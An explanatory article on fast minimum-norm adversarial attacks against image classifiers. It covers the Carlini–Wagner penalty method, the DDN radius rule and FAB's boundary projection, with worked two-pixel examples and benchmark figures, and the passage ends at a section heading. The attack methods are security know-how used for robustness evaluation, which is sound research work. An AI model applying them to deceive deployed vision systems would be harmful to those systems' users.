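# Fast minimum-norm attacks on image classifiers, from decoupled direction and norm to primal-dual methods

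## The smallest perturbation that changes a prediction, and why finding it was slow in 2018

A minimum-norm attack is an algorithm that searches for the smallest change to an input that makes a classifier err. The classifiers here are neural networks that label images. Researchers have known since 2013 that a change too slight for a person to notice can make such a network misclassify an image. They call the altered image an adversarial example and the change a perturbation, written δ. Evaluators measure the size of the smallest perturbation over many test images to learn how much interference a network tolerates before it fails.

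The accuracy of that measurement depends on the search for the perturbation, and in 2018 a good search was slow. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) reported that the most accurate attack then available for finding perturbations of small Euclidean length took more than 35 hours to process 1,000 photographs on one graphics card.

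### The problem

An image x is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one per pixel in grey-scale and three per pixel in colour. The network turns the list into one score per class (these scores are the logits) and predicts the class with the highest score. If y is the true class, the attack has to

minimise ‖δ‖, such that the network does not assign x + δ to y, and every entry of x + δ stays between 0 and 1.

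The second condition, the box constraint, allows any real value within a range, but image files store only 256 levels per entry. An attack that works with real numbers must therefore round its result, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found perturbations small enough for the rounding to matter.

The first condition is also awkward, because the predicted class changes in jumps and has no gradient for an algorithm to follow. Attacks therefore work with the logit margin L, which *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) defines as the score of the true class minus the highest score among the others. L is negative only when the network errs, and the inputs where L is zero form the decision boundary. L varies continuously with the pixels, and its gradient shows which changes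 lower it fastest.

Computing that gradient requires full knowledge of the network's architecture and weights, which is called white-box access. Evaluators assume this access because they want to know the worst case.

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class, while a targeted attack has to reach one chosen class. The smallest untargeted perturbation is therefore the smallest of all the targeted ones, so an attacker can find it by running a targeted attack once for every wrong class and keeping the closest result. On a ten-class problem, this takes nine times the computation. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) use targeting only to steer the search. If a run aimed at "cat" produces an image classified as "dog", they still count it as an error.

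### Four norms and a two-pixel example

Which perturbation is smallest depends on the norm. Of the four in common use, ℓ0 counts the changed entries, ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes, ℓ2 is the Euclidean length, and ℓ∞ is the largest single change. None of them matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner concede, but they are easy to compute and nearly all the literature uses them.

A classifier with two pixels shows how much the choice matters. Let x = (0.5, 0.5), and let the margin after a perturbation be

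L = 1 − 4δ₁ − 3δ₂.

To reach the boundary, 4δ₁ + 3δ₂ has to equal 1. By Hölder's inequality, that sum is at most the ℓp norm of δ times the ℓq norm of (4, 3), where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and ℓq is called the dual norm of ℓp. So the ℓp norm of δ must be at least 1 divided by the dual norm of (4, 3), and for a linear margin some perturbation has exactly that norm.

| Norm of δ | Dual norm of (4, 3) | Smallest distance | Perturbation that attains it |
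|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | ℓ2: 5 | 0.2 | (0.16, 0.12) |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1: 7 | 1/7 ≈ 0.143 | (1/7, 1/7) |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞: 4 | 0.25 | (0.25, 0) |
| ℓ0 | none | 1 entry | (0.25, 0) |

In ℓ∞ both pixels move by the same amount, because moving the second as far as the first doesn't increase the norm. In ℓ1 the whole change goes into the first pixel, where each unit lowers the margin most. ℓ0 is not a true norm and has no dual, so we find the answer by counting how many entries must change. The first pixel can rise by 0.5 before it reaches the edge of the box, which would lower the margin by 2, so changing one entry is enough.

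The box doesn't affect these answers, but it easily could. If the first pixel had started at 0.9, with the same margin formula, it could have risen by only 0.1. The second pixel would then have had to change by 0.2 to make up the rest, and the ℓ2 distance would have grown from 0.2 to about 0.224.

The same division gives an estimate for a real network, which is not linear. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, approximate the boundary with each wrong class by a flat surface. The distance to that surface is the gap between the two classes' scores divided by the dual norm of the gap's gradient. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is piecewise linear, so the estimate is exact, ignoring the box constraint, as long as the path to the boundary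 stays within one linear piece. Attacks take many steps because the path usually leaves that piece.

### Every attack gives an upper bound

Any perturbation that fools the network is at least as large as the smallest one, so the distance an attack finds is an upper bound on the true distance. When two attacks find different distances for the same image, the smaller is always the better estimate. A weak attack finds distances that are too large, which makes the network look more robust than it is. If an attack finds no perturbation, that does not prove that none exists.

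Computing the true distance is possible in principle, but *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proved that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given distance is NP-complete, so there is probably no method that is efficient in every case. Exact solvers do finish on small networks, where researchers can use the results to measure the error in the distances that attacks find.

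Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, ran such a solver on a network with 72 hidden units, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The solver finished on 38 of 90 targeted ℓ∞ problems. On those, Carlini and Wagner's attack found an average distance of 0.042, compared with a true average of 0.038, but in many instances the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result. Gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and become stuck in local minima. A small step towards the true minimum fixed this, while random steps mostly did not. Marro and Lombardi got a tighter result by running seven attacks and keeping the best perturbation for each image, which overestimated the exact distance by 2.04% to 4.65% on average. All of these networks are tiny by current standards. Nobody can compute the true distances for networks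 of ordinary size, so we don't know how far attacks overestimate them there.

The gap can be very large when the gradients are useless, which is called gradient masking. The two-pixel classifier shows one way this happens. Multiplying all its scores by 1,000 leaves every prediction and every distance the same. But many attacks follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the probabilities the network computes from its scores. At x, the scaling reduces the probability of the wrong class from about 27% to e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient is proportional to that probability, so it is also zero, and the attack never leaves its starting point even though the boundary is still 0.2 away. Dividing the margin by the dual norm of its gradient avoids this particular problem, because the factor of 1,000 cancels.

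*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in networks trained on voting data, and traces them to floating-point instability in models that had become completely confident. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Some used steps that cannot be differentiated, some added randomness, and some chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Attacks adapted to each of the seven broke six completely and one partially.

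They also list warning signs. The one most relevant to minimum-norm attacks is a success rate below 100% when the size of the perturbation is unlimited. Such an attack can replace the whole image, so it should always succeed, and a lower rate points to a failing attack. Minimum-norm attacks have no preset limit, so running one includes this check.

### Fixing the radius in advance

Fixed-budget attacks avoid this difficulty by solving an easier problem. They set a radius ε beforehand and look for any perturbation within it that causes an error. The standard example is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used both to test and to train networks in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. In its ℓ∞ form, each step moves every pixel up or down by a small amount α, whichever increases the loss. The projection then returns any pixel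 more than ε from its original value to the edge of the permitted range. Rony and colleagues point out that this problem is easier because the constraint depends only on δ and a simple formula restores it whenever a step breaks it, whereas no such formula moves an image to the nearest point that the network misclassifies.

PGD is good at maximizing the loss within a fixed radius. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points but with nearly the same loss, which suggests that gradient methods can't find a much higher loss at that radius.

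But a PGD run only shows whether the attack succeeds at a given ε. In the two-pixel example with ε = 0.1 in ℓ∞, the margin can fall by at most 0.7, so the attack correctly finds nothing. With ε = 0.2, it can fall by 1.4, and the attack succeeds. The true distance, 1/7, lies between these two values. Locating it to within 0.001 by repeatedly halving the interval takes seven more full attacks.

Evaluators face the same problem when they report robust accuracy, the share of images that the network still classifies correctly when perturbations up to some radius are allowed. PGD needs a new run for each radius, whereas a minimum-norm attack needs only one, because robust accuracy at any radius ε is the share of images whose distance exceeds ε. If five images have distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, robust accuracy is 60% at radius 0.25 and 20% at radius 0.45. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial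 Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) describes the minimum-norm problem as more general and harder than the fixed-budget problem, because solving it is equivalent to solving the fixed-budget problem for every radius.

### Weighing the norm against the error

The most accurate ℓ2 attack of the time took on the minimum-norm problem directly. Carlini and Wagner dropped the misclassification constraint and put a penalty in its place. In the untargeted ℓ2 version the attack minimises

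‖δ‖² + c · max(L, 0).

The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second grows with the remaining margin and is zero once the network misclassifies the image. The weight c sets the balance between them. To keep each pixel between 0 and 1, the attack writes it as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and adjusts w instead. The resulting problem is unconstrained, so Adam, a standard gradient optimiser, can handle it.

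The difficulty is choosing c. In the two-pixel example, the best direction is (4, 3). Up to the boundary at t = 0.2, a move of length t in that direction gives a total of t² + c(1 − 5t), which is smallest at t = 2.5c. With c = 0.04, the attack stops at t = 0.1, halfway to the boundary, and the network still classifies the image correctly. The attack reaches the boundary only if c is at least 0.08.

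For any linear margin, the threshold weight is 2L/g², where L is the starting margin and g is the length of the gradient. If the gradient is ten times as long and the margin is the same, the threshold is a hundred times smaller. Margins and gradients vary across images and networks, so no single weight works for all of them.

A very large weight guarantees a misclassification, but Carlini and Wagner found that the attack's first steps then reduce the margin without limiting the norm. If the decision boundary is curved, the attack crosses it farther from the image than necessary. When they varied the weight c on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded below 0.1 and always succeeded above 1, but with larger perturbations. Rony and colleagues plotted the best weight for each MNIST image in their 2018 paper and found values from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a ratio of about 65,000. Networks trained on adversarial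 examples often needed higher weights than ordinary ones.

Carlini and Wagner also compared seven penalties, and the best produced perturbations about a third the size of the worst. Cross-entropy did badly because its gradient averaged 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the adversarial example, a problem related to gradient masking. A weight large enough to get the search moving was therefore far too large by the end. A penalty on the logits avoids this problem within a run, but its best weight still differs between images.

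So the attack has to search for the weight. It tries one, runs the optimiser, raises the weight if the network still classifies the image correctly and lowers it otherwise, then repeats. Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of 10,000 steps, or up to 200,000 steps per image. They aimed for the smallest weight that succeeds, which in 70% of cases gave a perturbation within 5% of the best over all weights.

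Rony and colleagues ran a lighter version, with nine rounds and early stopping. It still averaged 54,007 gradient computations on MNIST, 36,009 on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and 21,309 on the larger ones of ImageNet. Cutting the search to four rounds of 25 steps on ImageNet made the average perturbation more than three times as large (1.58 against 0.47). Faster methods existed, such as DeepFool, which steps repeatedly to the boundary of a linear approximation of the classifier, but on MNIST DeepFool found no adversarial example for about a quarter of the images.

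### What "slow" means

Papers on these attacks report computation in iterations, gradients, queries or seconds, which are hard to convert into one another. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) counts queries, where a query is either one forward pass through the network to compute the scores or one backward pass to compute the gradient. Each gradient takes two queries because the backward pass needs a forward pass before it, so the 54,007 gradients on MNIST come to about 108,000 queries.

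Iterations are the least reliable measure, because attacks do different amounts of work in each. A plain gradient attack makes one forward and one backward pass per iteration. Croce and Hein's attack makes two forward passes and one backward, so 1,000 iterations take 3,000 queries instead of 2,000. The definition of "query" also varies between papers. Pintor and colleagues count only forward passes, which roughly halves the figure for most attacks.

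An attack's running time determines how long a user waits, but it depends on the size of the network, the hardware and the code. In the 2018 timings, the penalty attack used fewer than half as many gradients on ImageNet as on MNIST but took 149 times as long. Code alone can make a large difference. Cinà and colleagues timed two closely related ℓ∞ attacks from different software libraries on CIFAR-10. Each made just under 2,000 passes, but one took 692 seconds and the other 282.

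By any of these measures, most of the penalty attack's computation went into finding the weight c again for every image. The first faster method, published in 2018, removed this weight and needed only 100 to 1,000 gradients.

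## 2018: decoupled direction and norm (DDN)

Decoupled direction and norm (DDN) is an ℓ2 attack that sets the length of the perturbation to a radius ε at every step and uses the gradient only to choose its direction. It then makes ε slightly smaller if the network misclassifies the perturbed image and slightly larger if it doesn't. Rony and colleagues used 100 gradients per image and got results close to those of Carlini and Wagner's attack, and sometimes better.

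### One iteration

The attack starts at the original image, with δ = 0 and ε = 1. Rony and colleagues then repeat the following steps K times, where K is fixed in advance:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current image.
2. Rescale the gradient to length α and add it to δ. (A targeted attack uses the loss for the target class and subtracts.)
3. If the network misclassifies the current image, the one from before this step, multiply ε by 1 − γ. Otherwise multiply it by 1 + γ.
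4. Rescale δ to length ε, which puts x + δ on a sphere of radius ε around the original image.
5. Clip every entry to the range from 0 to 1 and, optionally, round it to the nearest of the 256 levels that an image file can store.

DDN returns the misclassified image closest to the original among those it visited. Step 3 needs no extra forward pass, because computing the gradient already gives the prediction. Each iteration therefore takes one gradient computation, or two queries.

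The printed algorithm differs slightly from the paper's text and diagram. It adds up the raw steps, whereas in the text and diagram each step starts from the current, rescaled point. *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) also describes DDN as stepping from the rescaled point.

The two-pixel classifier with margin L = 1 − 4δ₁ − 3δ₂ illustrates the benefit of separating direction from norm. Suppose the attack has reached δ = (0.3, 0), where the margin is −0.2 and the network misclassifies the image. The gradient points along (0.8, 0.6), so a step with α = 0.1 leads to (0.38, 0.06). Because the image was already misclassified, the attack reduces the radius from 0.3 to 0.285. Rescaling to this radius gives about (0.282, 0.044), where the margin is −0.26. The perturbation is now shorter, yet the margin is more negative because the direction has improved.

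The step length α determines how far the direction can turn. Rony and colleagues start it at 1 and lower it to 0.01 along half a cosine wave, so it changes slowly at the start and end of the run and fastest in the middle. If the perturbation is 0.2 long and the gradient is at right angles to it, a step of 1 turns it by 79 degrees and a step of 0.01 by only 3. The attack can therefore move away from a bad direction early in the run and make small corrections later.

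### A yes/no decision instead of a weight

Carlini and Wagner's attack adds the squared norm to a weighted penalty, so the two have to be on comparable scales. DDN instead sets the norm equal to a radius (before clipping and rounding) and adjusts that radius using only the predicted class. Multiplying a network's scores by ten changes the best penalty weight but not the predictions, so DDN's sequence of radii stays the same as long as the gradient keeps its direction.

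DDN also gets feedback sooner. Each time it computes a gradient, it tests whether the current radius is too small in the current direction, whereas the penalty attack needs an entire optimisation run, of up to 10,000 steps, to test whether one value of the weight is too low. A radius may seem too small only because the direction is still poor, but a later step can correct this with little extra computation.

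This design also lets DDN use the cross-entropy loss, which worked badly as a penalty because its gradient changes so much on the way to the boundary. DDN avoids this problem by scaling every gradient to the same length. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, but it can't outweigh the norm because DDN doesn't combine the two in a weighted sum. However, normalisation assumes a nonzero gradient, as Zhang and colleagues note, so an extremely confident network can still stop the attack. Pintor and colleagues later switched to the logit margin partly for this reason.

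### Why γ is 0.05

Rony and colleagues derived γ from the way files store images. The smallest possible change to an 8-bit image moves one entry by one level, which has norm 1/255. Since the attack rounds its images, a change to a single entry comes out as one level whenever it is below 1.5/255, or about 0.0059. The radius should be able to fall that far within K steps, even if the network errs at every one of them:

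ε₀(1 − γ)ᴷ < 1.5/255, so γ > 1 − (1.5/(255 ε₀))^(1/K).

With ε₀ = 1 and K = 100, the right-hand side is 0.0501, which they rounded to 0.05. The rounded value is slightly too small, since 100 reductions of 5% leave a radius of 0.00592, when it should be below 0.00588. The first update is also always an increase, because the attack starts from a correctly classified image. The difference hardly matters in practice, because few images lie so close to the boundary.

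They kept γ = 0.05 for runs of 300 and 1,000 steps, although the formula would allow a value as low as about 0.005 for 1,000 steps. For 20 steps, the formula would require 0.23.

The same constant determines how finely the attack searches once it has found the right direction. At the closest point of the boundary, the sphere just touches the boundary, and the gradient is parallel to δ. Further steps no longer turn the perturbation, so only the radius changes, and it alternates between the two sides. One increase and one decrease multiply it by

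(1 + γ)(1 − γ) = 1 − γ²,

which is 0.9975 for γ = 0.05. Each pair of steps therefore reduces the radius by 0.25%, although the individual steps are twenty times as large.

### A complete run, and the starting radius

In the two-pixel example the boundary is 0.2 away, and the gradient always points the right way, so a run shows the behaviour of the radius alone. (The example ignores the box constraint, since the first points would lie outside it.)

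The original image is correctly classified, so the radius first rises to 1.05. The network misclassifies the image at that radius, and the radius then shrinks by 5% per step. After 32 reductions it is 0.203, and the image is still misclassified. The 33rd reduction takes it to 0.193, which is too small to reach the boundary. The next increase gives 0.2029. The radius then alternates between decreases and increases, and the larger value slowly falls to 0.2024, then 0.2019, and eventually 0.2004 after 45 steps in total. Two steps later, the larger value is also too small to reach the boundary. The radius therefore rises twice in a row, to 0.210, and the slow decline starts again. By step 86 the best perturbation has norm 0.2001.

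A third of a 100-step run has thus gone on shrinking a radius that was five times too large. The starting radius matters because the radius can change by only 5% per step:

| Starting radius | Steps until the radius first crosses 0.2 | Best perturbation at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 0.203 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.209 |
| 8/255 ≈ 0.031 | 38 | 0.200 |

DDN takes about as long when the initial radius is too small as when it is too large. But a run that starts too large has a misclassified image after its first step, which it then improves, while a run that starts too small has none until the radius reaches the boundary. The run from 8/255 would have failed if it had stopped after 20 steps.

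Software libraries use different defaults. Foolbox, a collection of attacks, keeps the original radius of 1 and γ of 0.05. In SecML-Torch's source code, the DDN wrapper starts from a radius of 8/255, and its documentation describes a γ that decays during the run, which would make the late oscillations smaller. When Pintor and colleagues compared attacks, they tried five starting radii between 0.03 and 3.

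Zhang and colleagues ran DDN with its default settings on CIFAR-10 and found a mean norm of 0.63 after 20 steps, compared with 0.21 after 100. From a starting radius of 1, twenty steps can't bring the radius below 0.396, so the shorter run mostly couldn't reach 0.21, whatever direction it found. A γ of 0.23 would have suited that run better. On ImageNet, the 20-step mean was 1.18, far above the minimum radius, so the schedule doesn't fully explain that result, and poor directions or rounding must have contributed.

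### Results on three datasets

Rony and colleagues attacked the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, using the same network designs as Carlini and Wagner. For ImageNet, they attacked a standard pre-trained Inception V3 network on 1,000 randomly chosen validation images that were correctly classified. The times below cover all 1,000 images on one graphics card. The mean distances include only successful attacks, while the median distances count each failure as the distance to a uniform grey image.

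| Dataset | Attack | Success | Mean ℓ2 | Median ℓ2 | Gradients per image | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 1.396 | 1.412 | 54,007 | 857 |
| MNIST | DDN, 100 steps | 100% | 1.456 | 1.451 | 100 | 1.5 |
| MNIST | DDN, 1,000 steps | 100% | 1.424 | 1.434 | 1,000 | 14.9 |
| MNIST | DeepFool | 75.4% | 1.969 | 2.291 | 98 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 0.154 | 0.145 | 36,009 | 1,793 |
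| CIFAR-10 | DDN, 100 steps | 100% | 0.150 | 0.133 | 100 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN, 1,000 steps | 100% | 0.148 | 0.132 | 1,000 | 47.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 99.7% | 0.180 | 0.150 | 25 | – |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 0.469 | 0.398 | 21,309 | 127,756 |
| ImageNet | DDN, 100 steps | 99.6% | 0.383 | 0.323 | 100 | 594 |
| ImageNet | DDN, 1,000 steps | 100% | 0.362 | 0.319 | 1,000 | 5,934 |
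| ImageNet | DeepFool | 98.5% | 0.380 | 0.266 | 41 | – |

On ImageNet, DDN with 100 steps took under ten minutes, while Carlini and Wagner's attack took 215 times as long. DDN's perturbations were also 18% smaller on average. On MNIST, DDN's perturbations were larger on average than Carlini and Wagner's, by 4% after 100 steps and 2% after 1,000. Running DDN for 1,000 steps instead of 100 shrank its average perturbation by only 1.5% to 6%, so most of the reduction came in the first 100 steps.

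With equal compute, the difference was much larger. Rony and colleagues also limited Carlini and Wagner's attack to 100 steps and tuned its learning rate and weight separately for each dataset, but used the same DDN settings for all of them. With a single fixed weight, the older attack had a mean perturbation norm of 1.592 on MNIST, 0.173 on CIFAR-10 and 0.986 on ImageNet.

The targeted tests covered all nine wrong classes on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 100 random classes per image on ImageNet. With 1,000 steps, DDN's mean norm was almost the same as Carlini and Wagner's on MNIST (1.951 against 1.948) and 2.5% larger on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, Rony and colleagues compared their results with Carlini and Wagner's published figures. With 100 steps, DDN's mean norm was smaller for the hardest target class of each image (1.71 against 2.22) but larger over all targets (1.03 against 0.96), where DDN needed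 300 steps to achieve a smaller mean. Their conclusion that 100 steps of DDN were already better therefore holds only for the hardest targets.

DDN needs so little computation that it also became practical to train networks on its images. Rony and colleagues reported that a CIFAR-10 network trained this way had a robust accuracy of 67.6% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, compared with 56.1% for a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against ℓ∞ perturbations.

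### DeepFool, rounding and later tests

On ImageNet, DeepFool's median norm of 0.266 was well below DDN's at any number of steps, and it used only 41 gradients. Its mean was also slightly below that of DDN with 100 steps. Rony and colleagues wrote that DDN had the better mean, but this is true only from 300 steps. However, DeepFool found no adversarial example for 1.5% of the images, and its mean excludes them. The gap between its mean and median also suggests that some of its successful perturbations were much larger than necessary. DeepFool did far worse on networks trained to resist attacks. On the CIFAR-10 network trained with DDN, its mean norm was 1.53, compared with 0.87 for DDN.

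DDN rounded its images to 256 levels at every iteration so they could be saved as ordinary files. An Inception V3 input has 268,203 entries. If a perturbation of norm 0.32 were spread evenly over them, each would change by about 0.0006. That is less than a third of the half-level change needed to survive rounding, so rounding would erase the whole perturbation. Real perturbations are uneven, so some changes survive and others are rounded up to a full level.

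Zhang and colleagues measured how rounding affects their boundary projection attack. On ImageNet, its mean perturbation norm was 1.43 when they rounded only at the end of 100 steps and 0.32 when they rounded after every step, because later steps could then compensate for the rounding. An attack that works with real numbers can therefore appear to find smaller perturbations than DDN and still produce worse image files. Rounding may explain part of DeepFool's lead in the median, but nobody has published the rounded DeepFool results needed to check this.

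In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues rounded the images from every attack. With 100 gradients each, DDN had a mean distortion of 0.43 on ImageNet and Carlini and Wagner's attack had 1.70. They point out that such a short run puts the older attack at a disadvantage, so the result is evidence of DDN's speed but little evidence of its final accuracy. Their own attack, boundary projection, did better than DDN on ImageNet (0.28) and slightly better on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, DDN had the smaller mean (0.21 against 0.30) and succeeded more often. They attribute DDN's weakness to oscillation, since it gets near the best perturbation quickly but then keeps crossing the boundary. Boundary projection tries to move along the boundary instead.

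DDN did not always find the smallest perturbation, even with 1,000 steps. When Rony and colleagues kept the smallest perturbation that DDN, DeepFool or Carlini–Wagner found for each MNIST image, the mean norm was 1.378, so DDN's mean of 1.424 was at least 3% too large. On the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained for robustness, DDN's perturbations were smaller on average than Carlini–Wagner's (1.84 against 2.08), but keeping the smallest of the three attacks' perturbations for each image gave a mean of 1.69.

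In their 2020 work on augmented Lagrangian attacks, Rony and colleagues tested DDN again and combined results from three ImageNet networks. DDN's typical median perturbation norm was 0.50, better than Carlini and Wagner's 0.57, but newer attacks reached about 0.35. On CIFAR-10, all the ℓ2 attacks had medians between 0.38 and 0.43. DDN did best on an MNIST network trained to have provable robustness. With 1,000 steps, it succeeded on 99.3% of the images and had the lowest median of any attack tested (0.97), while Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on fewer than 3%. Pintor and colleagues found that DDN also took the least time per query of the ℓ2 attacks they compared, because rescaling a vector is about the simplest way to control its norm. On an undefended MNIST network, it needed 3.4 milliseconds per query, compared with 4.5 for their own attack and 10.2 for Croce and Hein's.

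### The Adversarial Vision Challenge

Rony and Hafemann entered DDN in a competition at NIPS 2018 (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020, *Adversarial Vision Challenge*). Their team came first of 96 participants in untargeted attacks and third in both targeted attacks and robust models. The organisers ranked attacks by median ℓ2 distance against the five strongest defences, on 64×64-pixel photographs.

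The team could submit up to 1,000 inputs per image to a defended network and see only the predicted class. DDN needs gradients, so it couldn't run on that network. The team instead ran DDN and a simpler one-step attack on eleven networks of their own and kept only the direction of each perturbation. They then searched along each direction for the defended network's boundary and refined the best result with a random walk that used only predicted classes.

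DDN's radius rule therefore did not affect the final distances. The win shows that the directions transferred well to unknown networks, and the team observed that they transferred better when its own networks had been trained on adversarial examples. For targeted attacks, the method often found no adversarial image, and the team then submitted a training photograph of the target class.

### Why the method is limited to ℓ2

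Rescaling suits ℓ2 because the shortest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary is parallel to the gradient at that point. Adding the gradient and rescaling then leaves the perturbation's direction unchanged, so the update settles at the ℓ2 solution.

With another norm, DDN still settles on the direction of the gradient, which no longer gives the smallest perturbation. In the two-pixel example, that direction meets the boundary at (0.16, 0.12). This perturbation has an ℓ1 norm of 0.28, while the smallest possible is 0.25, at (0.25, 0). Its ℓ∞ norm is 0.16, while the smallest possible is 0.143.

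These errors are small because there are only two pixels, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries. If the margin were linear and one entry of its gradient were ten times as large as each of the others, the ℓ1 norm would be almost ten times the minimum, because the perturbation would spread over every entry when changing only the one with the largest gradient would be enough (ignoring the box). The radius has no effect on the ℓ0 norm, since multiplying a perturbation by a nonzero constant does not change how many of its entries are nonzero.

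Pintor and colleagues give a related reason. Forcing every perturbation to have a size of exactly ε makes it hard to explore nearby points and find a good direction, especially under sparse norms. They therefore replaced the rescaling with a projection suited to each norm.

Rescaling and ℓ1 projection give different results within three steps. Suppose the attack starts at δ = 0 with an ℓ1 radius of 0.25 and adds (0.4, 0.3), a step along the gradient, each time. Rescaling returns (0.143, 0.107) after every step, and the network never misclassifies the input. The ℓ1 projection subtracts the same amount from both entries and sets any that would become negative to zero. It gives (0.175, 0.075), then (0.225, 0.025), then (0.25, 0), which is the closest point on the boundary in ℓ1 distance.

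## 2019: following the decision boundary with the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB)

DDN sets its radius using only the predicted class, so the radius changes by 5% at every step regardless of the distance to the boundary. Dividing the margin by the dual norm of its gradient gives an estimate of this distance. The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which Croce and Hein introduced in 2019, uses this estimate to go straight to the boundary and then follows it towards the original image. It has no radius or step size to set, and it works for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

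### DeepFool and its weakness

The idea of stepping to an estimated boundary comes from *DeepFool*, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015). Their attack approximates each class's score by a linear function at the current point, which turns the boundary with every wrong class into a hyperplane (a flat surface). It steps to the nearest hyperplane, recomputes the approximation there, and repeats until the predicted class changes, which usually takes fewer than three iterations. It then lengthens the perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that the method is greedy and does not guarantee the smallest perturbation.

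DeepFool's main weakness is that every step after the first aims for the boundary nearest to the current point, and nothing draws the search back towards the original image. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, measured the consequences on a CIFAR-10 network. Many of DeepFool's perturbations were about 10% too long, since the share that still fooled the network dropped sharply only when they were shortened to about 90% of their original length. Many also pointed in the wrong direction, because they did not meet the boundary at a right angle as the shortest ℓ2 perturbation does. Adding a step that projects the perturbation onto the gradient at the boundary reduced the median norm from 0.15 to 0.10, but required 32 gradients instead of 14. FAB already contained a gentler version of this correction.

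### One iteration of FAB

Let x be the original image and z the current point, with z = x at the start. Each iteration has five steps:

1. Compute the scores and their gradients at z, and choose the wrong class whose approximate boundary is closest by the dual-norm estimate.
2. Find the point of the chosen hyperplane that is closest to z, and the point of the same hyperplane that is closest to x, both within the box. Let u be the step from z to its projection, and v the step from x to its projection.
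3. Compute the weight α = min(‖u‖ / (‖u‖ + ‖v‖), α_max), using the norm under attack.
4. Move to (1 − α)(z + ηu) + α(x + ηv), and clip the result to the box.
5. If the network misclassifies the new point, save it if it is the closest so far. Then move 10% of the way back to x, so that the perturbation keeps a fraction β = 0.9 of its size.

The factor η is slightly above 1, so the attack goes past the hyperplane and is more likely to cross the true boundary. Croce and Hein used η = 1.05 and α_max = 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, they used η = 1.3 and α_max = 0.05.

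The hyperplane is an approximation computed at z, so it is most accurate near z. The weight α balances staying in that region against moving toward the projection of x, which is the better guess at the smallest perturbation if the boundary is flat. When z is already close to the boundary, ‖u‖ is small, so α is small and the attack stays near z. The projection of x gets more weight as z gets farther from the boundary, but the cap α_max always keeps that weight low.

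Suppose the search on the two-pixel classifier with L = 1 − 4δ₁ − 3δ₂ has reached δ = (0.2, 0), where the margin is 0.2. A DeepFool step moves to the boundary point nearest to δ, (0.232, 0.024), which has norm 0.233. The boundary point nearest to the original image is (0.16, 0.12), with norm 0.2. The formula gives α = 0.04/0.24 ≈ 0.17, which the cap lowers to 0.1. Without extrapolation (η = 1), FAB moves to (0.225, 0.034), with norm 0.227, which removes a tenth of the DeepFool step's sideways error.

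The backward step removes another tenth of what remains, because it shrinks the whole perturbation. On this flat boundary, the two corrections together reduce the sideways error by about 18% per iteration once the search has settled. After ten iterations, 14% of the error is left, compared with 35% for the backward step alone. If the box constraints are ignored, the correction in SuperDeepFool corresponds to α = 1 at a point exactly on the boundary. It removes the whole error in one step if the boundary is flat, but relies more heavily on the linear approximation.

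### Projection onto a hyperplane within the box

DeepFool ignores the box when it computes its step and clips the result afterwards, which can waste many steps. When the first pixel starts at 0.9 and can rise by only 0.1, DeepFool's first ℓ2 step is (0.16, 0.12), which clipping reduces to (0.1, 0.12), leaving a margin of 0.24. Each later step also puts most of its change in the first pixel, where clipping cancels it, so the step reduces the margin by only 36%. FAB's projection accounts for the limit and goes directly to (0.1, 0.2), the closest boundary point inside the box.

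Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, had shown how to compute this projection exactly by sorting the image's d entries, which takes O(d log d) time. The sorting order depends on the norm. For ℓ1, it depends on the size of the gradient. The entry with the largest gradient moves first, as far as the box allows, then the next largest, until the approximate margin reaches zero. For ℓ∞, all entries with a nonzero gradient move by the same amount, and each stops when it reaches its limit while the others continue, so the order depends on how much room each entry has. For ℓ2, entries move in proportion to their gradients, so the order depends on the room divided by the size of the gradient.

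When the hyperplane lies entirely outside the box, FAB moves each entry to the limit that brings the point closer to the hyperplane, then computes a new approximation from that corner.

### A run in ℓ2

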